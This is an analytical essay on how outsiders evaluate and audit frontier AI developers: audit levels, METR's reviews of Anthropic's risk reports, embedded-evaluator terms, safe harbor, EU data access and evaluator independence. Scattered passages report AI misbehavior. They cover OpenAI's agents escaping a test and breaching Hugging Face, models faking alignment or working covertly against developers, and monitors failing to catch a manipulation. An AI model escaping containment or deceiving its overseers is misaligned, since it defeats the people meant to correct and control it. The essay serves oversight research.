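AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors at this level depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all such developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At AAL-2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including how it secures its models and makes safety decisions.

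At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, and the manipulation experiment suggests that AAL-4 is so ambitious because even probes with access to every hidden layer often failed to detect a simple swap.

The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, so a company could receive an AAL-2 audit and do badly in it. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which may happen within days for a chatbot.

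An advocacy group's test of a public product doesn't appear on this scale because the paper defines a frontier AI audit as one with deep access to non-public information. The paper describes tests of public products as valuable but insufficient. That is fair for claims about a company's internal security, but less fair for harms such as addiction to chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, which the paper also includes in the scope of audits, since users meet those harms in the public product.

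### What a confidential report changed

METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows what non-public information can add, even without new tests. Anthropic had published a *Risk Report* (2026), which uses eight claims to argue that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models.

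Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the models' training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

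The confidential material didn't change the conclusion that the risk was low, but it did change the reasons for it. If the risk is low mainly because current models can't do enough damage, it has to be reassessed for each new model, whereas if good monitoring were the main reason, a more capable model might be nearly as safe. Someone who read only the public version could easily have missed this difference.

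Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's document. They could therefore judge whether the document's evidence supported its claims, but not whether it left out something worse. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

### Why access is not evidence

In its article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), the think tank Brookings objects to treating access as an achievement in itself and asks how outsiders can ensure that the access AI companies have promised leads to useful results.

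METR's next assessment of Anthropic gives the objection some support. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had much more access, and they studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. The public therefore got a better-informed opinion but saw less of the evidence behind it. The earlier, lightweight October review was published without redactions.

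Even with an employee's access, an evaluator can remain uncertain about what the evidence means. METR writes that much of the redacted material it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

But METR's access did produce a disagreement with Anthropic that outsiders can use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers can't check this themselves, but they can ask Anthropic about it, knowing that an informed outsider raised the question.

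Brookings' warning therefore applies mostly to what reaches the public. A small test with published prompts and replies may give a parent more usable evidence than a deep investigation whose details are secret, if a small test can answer the question.

### What an advocacy group can establish alone

NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) recognizes that some evaluations need no help from the company. These include many that matter to ordinary users. An advocacy group can prove that a chatbot gives a 13-year-old a dangerous diet, encourages her to depend on it or fails to mention a hotline when she describes a crisis. It can also show that a parental control is easy to get around or that a product breaks a public promise, and it can estimate how often the model fails on prompts like the ones the group tested.

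A group can find out whether a system treats people unequally if it can ask the same question many times, changing only the name, dialect or language. It can do this with a public chatbot. To test hiring software or a bank's credit model, it would need the cooperation of the company that uses it, a legal right of access, or applicants willing to share their results.

Proving safety is much harder, because tests can miss rare failures. If a group sends 1,000 independent prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate for such prompts could still be about 0.3%, since at that rate 1,000 prompts would produce no failures about 5% of the time. An advocacy group that finds nothing wrong should say how thoroughly it tested and avoid calling the product safe.

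A group with ordinary user accounts can't find out whether a company's agents are misbehaving inside its data centers, whether the model weights are secure against theft, or whether a model has hidden abilities. It also usually can't prove that a company knew about a fault unless documents come out through a leak or a lawsuit.

Only the company has all the logs that would show how often a harm happens to real users, but users can usually save their own conversations and give them to a group they trust. People who had a bad experience would be more likely to volunteer, so the group couldn't calculate the rate for all users. It could still show that the harm had happened to real people, and ask them or their families what happened after they closed the app, which the company's logs don't record.

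## Who grants access, on what terms, and with what legal protection

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so an advocacy group can start testing without asking OpenAI. For more access than an ordinary user has, it needs an invitation from the company or a law that requires the company to grant it. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens without permission. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and European law gives some researchers a right to data from the largest platforms.

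### Testing without permission

People who open an account agree to the company's terms of service, which commonly require truthful registration details and forbid automated data collection and attempts to get around safeguards. A tester who poses as a 13-year-old therefore probably breaks the terms by signing up.

The usual penalty is an account ban, which can set testers back by weeks even when accounts are free. In the ChatGPT for Teens test, the only accounts that produced parental alerts had weeks of conversation history, which testers would have to rebuild after a ban.

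Evaluators in the United States face less risk of prosecution than they used to. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the main federal anti-hacking law. Two years later, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages dieting isn't obviously security research, and a company can still sue for breach of contract.

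Facebook shut out one project without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's research tools. The company said a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The commission's acting head of consumer protection replied that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

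A group that asks teenagers to donate their chatbot conversations could face the same objection if it uses software to copy the conversations. The objection would be weaker if users downloaded their own records and passed them on. In the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data.

X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the group published reports on hate speech on X. The company alleged that the group, which later tested ChatGPT, had collected posts in breach of X's terms and used another organization's login to a data service. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising but did not sue for defamation. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

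The ruling protects testers less than it might seem to. It relied partly on a California law against suits that aim to silence critics, and not every state has such a law. The losses X claimed came from advertisers' reaction to the reports rather than from the data collection, so a company that could show that the testing itself had cost it money would have a stronger case. A group also has to pay lawyers for months before a judge dismisses a suit, which may deter small groups.

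AI developers have also described as hacking what testers would consider ordinary red-teaming. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to hack its products, by which it meant writing prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles.

### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical commitment is not to suspend their accounts for the testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

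Companies can't easily tell researchers from people who want instructions for a weapon, because both can claim to be researchers and may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and give people with suspended accounts a transparent way to appeal. Vouching works better for a professor than for a youth group without a university affiliation. An appeal would help both, but only after the suspension has interrupted the test.

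Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, promise not to sue people who report security flaws under their disclosure rules. These promises are more useful to someone who finds a way to read other users' chats than to someone who finds that a chatbot helps teenagers hide an eating disorder, because the second finding involves no break-in. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs rewards programs for finding software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

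The broadest commitment so far is in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 for companies that must comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or use what they find to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

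This promise comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it may not cover an uninvited group. It accompanies a commitment to give free access to evaluators selected under criteria the company publishes. A group that only opened an account would have to argue that it also counts as an evaluator.

An advocacy group can therefore test a public chatbot now, but it often relies on the company choosing not to take action against it. A well-known children's charity has some protection because suing it would make the company look terrible, but a small group that few reporters have heard of has much less.

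### Invitations from Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, a company that invited evaluators usually kept control of what they could say. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers then approved the non-public information that could go into the public report.

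After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to go further. Anthropic gave details first, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to show the material to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions.

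Anthropic's terms for METR are generous by earlier standards. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, but withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. The six work separately from the rest of METR, which limits how many people could leak information.

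Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as text that would reproduce confidential intellectual property, but Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may always state what access it had.

According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs to see and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, and they can say whether they thought the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic gave it an unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 further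 questions over two months.

The redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used its right to disclose this and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. If a parliamentary committee could not get this information, an advocacy group is unlikely to. But the public did learn METR's main finding, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models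 on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Without the agreement, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of this.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations with separate assignments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

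| Assessor | Assignment | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
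| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo's team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It will see a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more during the assessment, and its report will list what OpenAI refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

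Critics have focused on the restrictions on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She argued that employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

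OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its rule about confirming what employees say is partly justified because an engineer's passing remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the most awkward testimony. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what was missing.

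### The five minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, sets out five conditions with which the two arrangements can be compared. Its more than 100 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's staff also signed, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want from companies where they hope to be embedded.

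| Minimum condition | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by the developer, no other significant business with it, no payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control | Mostly met | Mostly met for METR and Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organizations with different expertise, covering a range of risks and free to disagree | Not yet; only METR has this access | Partly met; four organizations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
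| Transparency about methods, access and findings, with narrow, time-limited redactions and direct contact with the board | Partly met; no veto, but Anthropic interprets the redaction categories | Partly met; Transluce can reach a board committee, but OpenAI's redaction rights are broad |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access equal to that of senior employees who assess the same risks | Mostly met, apart from model architecture | Not met |

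METR's independence looks sound under both agreements. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies let it use their models free. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favor, but OpenAI might still buy it one day, and that possibility weakens its independence.

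OpenAI has brought in more organizations than Anthropic, but the organizations' expertise overlaps. None of their first assignments covers biological weapons or teen safety. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, and it is talking to Hugging Face and others.

The letter allows companies to redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms restrict OpenAI a little more, since it can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

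The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is perhaps the most serious restriction on Transluce, because one of the main reasons to work inside a company is to examine models before the public has them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will at least read them. Parents and reporters will see only the findings about released models.

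Outsiders can't easily judge how well evaluators are protected from retaliation, because that depends on the wording of their contracts. METR and Transluce don't rely on the companies' money, but they do need the companies to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its first report, which could affect the report even if OpenAI makes no threats.

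On access, Anthropic comes much closer to what the letter asks for. But it withholds its models' architecture, and the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Anthropic says that evaluators also work with its competitors, as bank examiners work with many banks, and that architecture usually has little bearing on risk. It will consider sharing architecture in some cases. Not having it probably makes little difference to METR's work on monitoring and misbehavior.

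### The Hugging Face inquiry

An evaluator that arrives after an accident may have to accept whatever terms the company offers. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach as the only one by outsiders. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven questions both sides had agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

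Agreeing on questions beforehand is reasonable for a routine review but a poor way to investigate an accident, because the important question may become obvious only after the investigation has begun. American plane crash investigators choose their own questions and can compel people to produce evidence.

No law filled the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach did not qualify. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Hugging Face could presumably study its own records of the attack to learn what the agents did to its systems, but not why OpenAI failed to contain them.

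### Could an advocacy group get an invitation?

An advocacy group is unlikely to get an invitation like METR's. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behavior during training. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Even a group with excellent testers might struggle to pass the conflict-of-interest check if it is lobbying for a law OpenAI opposes.

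A narrow agreement would be more realistic and perhaps more useful. To find out why parental alerts failed, the Youth AI Safety Institute needs the records of a few dozen test accounts and an hour with an engineer, not access to how OpenAI trains its models. But if the agreement resembled Anthropic's lowest tier, the institute would need OpenAI's approval to publish. It could then learn why the alerts failed and be unable to tell parents, whereas it was free to publish everything it had found using ordinary accounts. An advocacy group should probably refuse access on those terms, or at least publish the results of its own test first.

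A group could also work through an embedded evaluator, for example by suggesting questions to Transluce, which already studies child safety. That depends on the goodwill of both the evaluator and the developer. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum recognizes this problem and asks companies to give independent researchers broader access alongside embedded evaluation.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

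### A legal right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives "vetted researchers" a right to request non-public data without a company's invitation. It applies to the very large platforms and search engines that must also pay for annual audits. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections, and whether the company's countermeasures work.

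A researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

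Article 40 also covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. To request this data, researchers at nonprofits don't have to belong to a research organization or be vetted by the regulator.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* called for detailed rules that would open platforms' data to nonprofits and investigative journalists. Nonprofits have since done better than journalists. Under the act's preamble, a research organization can be a civil society organization that does scientific research to support its public-interest mission. An advocacy group with a serious research team could therefore apply for non-public data, but one that mainly runs campaigns and occasionally commissions a test probably could not.

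The right to non-public data took effect only on October 29, 2025, after the European Commission had settled the procedure. The record on public data is longer, and much of it is disputes. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, obtained a provisional court order requiring X to provide data about the German election, but X contested the order. In October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A group that relies on Article 40 may have to wait for a regulator or a court to act, possibly until after the election it wants to study.

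Article 40 covers chatbots only in part, because it applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large, not to AI models. A chatbot built into a designated platform can come under the act, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed its chatbot Grok. A standalone chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and the threshold for a search engine is 45 million. But if the Commission designates ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that Article 40 doesn't cover conversations that aren't searches, such as a teenager's conversation about her diet.

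Where the Article 40 right applies, it could give researchers data on how often real users raise a dangerous subject, which is what testers with ordinary accounts most lack. Privacy would still limit how much of any conversation a researcher could see. The right doesn't cover the model's weights or a version without safety filters.

The AI Act, which regulates models, gives outsiders no similar right. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticized a draft for offering researchers and civil society no access to data, and the final law offers them none either. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the most widely capable models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. An advocacy group's specialist could in principle be appointed, but the office would choose which model to evaluate.

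### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Code of Practice adds that independent external evaluators should normally take part. It excuses a company that looked for qualified evaluators early and found none, so who counts as qualified can determine whether any external evaluator takes part.

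The AI Office is working on a scoring system to decide who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 where the office presented its proposal. An evaluator would need to understand the risk in question, be skilled in testing for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the idea but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

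A public scoring system could help small organizations, since a good score would help a little-known group gain access. It could just as easily entrench established ones. The office chose 20 organizations for the workshop from a public call, and 19 took part. Its criteria were experience in high-quality evaluations of such models and "thought leadership" in AI governance, particularly on systemic risk. A group that had spent years testing chatbots with teenagers could have met neither criterion.

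The risks that developers must assess also favor technical specialists. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An advocacy group has little to offer except on manipulation, where it could make a case if it has good evidence that chatbots foster dependence. It would probably have to work with a technical nonprofit or a university to score well on testing skill. Independence should be easier to show, unless, like the Youth AI Safety Institute, the group takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests.

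## Independence and who pays for the evaluation

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can choose what to test, how to test it and what to conclude without fear of losing something it needs. It may be freer in some of these choices than in others. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it drew its own conclusions but was limited to questions OpenAI had agreed to. An advocacy group with ordinary accounts can ask ChatGPT anything but may hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass a large donor.

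Fear of losing the developer's support can affect a report even if the developer makes no threats and the evaluator is honest. Most tests involve many small judgments, such as whether a borderline reply counts as harmful. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with the developer may decide each one in the developer's favor and sincerely believe each decision was right.

Suppose an auditor hopes for another $1 million of work from a client. It thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the work after a favorable report but only a 50% chance after an unfavorable one. Reporting bad news then costs the auditor, on average,

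(0.9 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 = $400,000

An auditor with many clients has less to lose if any one of them leaves. If someone other than the client awards the next contract and ignores the client's wishes, the auditor is as likely to be rehired after an unfavorable report as after a favorable one, and so loses nothing by reporting problems. The same reasoning applies to evaluators who work for free, because they may value access to a company's models as much as a fee.

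### Channels of influence

Fees are the most familiar channel of influence over an evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor's other business with a client can therefore threaten its independence as much as the audit fee does.

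Developers also give evaluators free credits for running tests on their models. If a developer withdrew these credits, an evaluator that had planned its research around them would have to run smaller tests or find the money elsewhere. The hope of future access can also influence an evaluator, even one that refuses both money and credits.

Donors can give a nonprofit an indirect financial tie to a company it evaluates. The nonprofit may take nothing from the developer but depend on a foundation whose main donor owns shares in it. If a damaging report lowers the share price, that donor loses money.

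People move in both directions between AI companies and evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the technical talent for assessments is likely to come from AI companies, whose former staff often own shares they can't yet sell. Evaluators may also hope to be hired by a company they are assessing. Friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings or job prospects, since a disclosure form can't cover everyone an evaluator would feel awkward criticizing.

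These pressures differ between kinds of evaluator, and they don't all favor the developer.

| Kind of evaluator | What it fears losing | Likely effect on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | Donations, members, press attention | Alarming findings, perhaps with more care around a funder's product |
| Academic lab | Grants, company data, free credits, students' job prospects | Avoidance of questions that companies dislike |
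| Technical nonprofit | Access, free credits, donors | Leniency toward the host company; attention to the risks its donors worry about |
| Government institute | Ministers' support, developers' consent to tests | Results that suit the government's plans for AI |
| Commercial auditor | The next contract | Leniency toward the client |

A government institute funded by taxpayers doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it is still exposed to political pressure. The British government announced its institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. The AI Security Institute, describing guidance from the international network of such institutes, writes that third-party evaluators play a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". A government that wants companies to adopt AI, or to build it at home, would prefer findings that the models are safe.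 It also has a reason to want honest tests, because it would be blamed for a disaster. Political pressure can also work against a developer. The Trump administration's hostility to Anthropic could tempt its officials to welcome a harsh finding about that company and suppress one about a competitor.

An advocacy group that needs donations has a reason to prefer alarming results, because a report that a chatbot behaved well attracts little press coverage. Money from AI companies would give it a reason to prefer favorable results. The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, since a group could be harsh on most products and lenient on those of the companies that fund it.

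### An experiment with pollution auditors

It's hard to measure how much a fee biases an evaluation, because usually nobody knows what an unbiased evaluator would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that could find this out. The economists ran it with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already required polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

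The economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the 233 in the treatment group, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers revisited some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
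- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports had been accurate.

Under the old system, the audits were close to useless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them.

Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so a shortage of competent or honest people can't explain the old results. Factories responded to the more accurate audits by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

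The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change its findings. It can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements, because the treatment combined them. A central fund that lets each developer choose its evaluator would copy only part of that treatment.

AI evaluation also requires more judgment than measuring smoke. An engineer can repeat a particulate reading with the same instrument, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a few organizations can assess the most advanced models. If there were only three evaluators, random assignment would probably send each of them back to the same developer soon. The Gujarat method would be easier to copy for hiring software in New York, where there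 are many employers and the audits use a standard calculation.

### Accenture, paid by Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first embedded evaluator of its most advanced models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will try to break the newest models' safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. It says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

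Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic financially the way a small audit firm would. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the executives who run the Anthropic project may still care a great deal about keeping it.

The two companies' other business with each other is a more serious conflict of interest. Accenture is Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, a tool that writes software, so some of its own work depends on the product's reputation. If Accenture found that Claude was unsafe, it could face awkward questions from its clients as well as from Anthropic. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum rejects evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, as Accenture does.

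Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case under that test, because a company can be a major customer without depending on the supplier for its survival. Anthropic's test covers whether the evaluator could survive a dispute with the developer, while the forum's also covers whether the evaluator would prefer to avoid one.

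None of this means Accenture's findings will be wrong. Its size may even help, since it can supply more staff than a nonprofit and afford to lose the contract. Readers will have more reason to believe Accenture if it publishes unfavorable findings about Claude that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private. A favorable report would need stronger evidence, preferably transcripts or results that someone else can check.

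### METR's money and friends

Unlike Accenture, which accepts payment from AI companies, METR says it has never taken funding from them. It also says it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of companies that build the most advanced models. It does use significant amounts of free credits from developers for evaluations, research and engineering.

Donations provide most of METR's money. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED, gave METR its first large institutional funding. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small income from advising the European AI Office on loss of control. Having many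 donors protects METR, because it could survive losing any one of the smaller ones.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to describe any potential conflict in writing, including how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They must then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. METR says it removes conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff apply it, and people who work among AI researchers may misjudge what would trouble an outsider.

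In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading because Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

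Most of the evidence about friendships comes from METR itself. In one report, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties, such as having lived with or dated people at the audited firm, would have to withdraw. METR could reduce the problem by keeping closely connected staff off particular assessments. It could also easily move offices, although that wouldn't remove existing social ties.

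Gyges also objects to the free credits, which could cost METR millions of dollars to buy. An evaluator that turns down cash but accepts the company's main product has still accepted something valuable, and I would add that the amount matters.

METR could make the dependence easier to judge by publishing the value of each company's credits and what it would do without them.

The essay's other complaint is that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. That is a problem of capacity, and growing much larger would not make METR more independent if it kept the same friends and donors.

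#### What the donors own

The argument about donors begins with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges writes that its primary funders are investors in Anthropic and that it supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR's website names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving in its list of supporters, though it says there are many others.

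Some of the investments are on the public record. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, both of which appear on METR's list. The announcement shows that these donors bought shares in 2021, but not whether they still own them.

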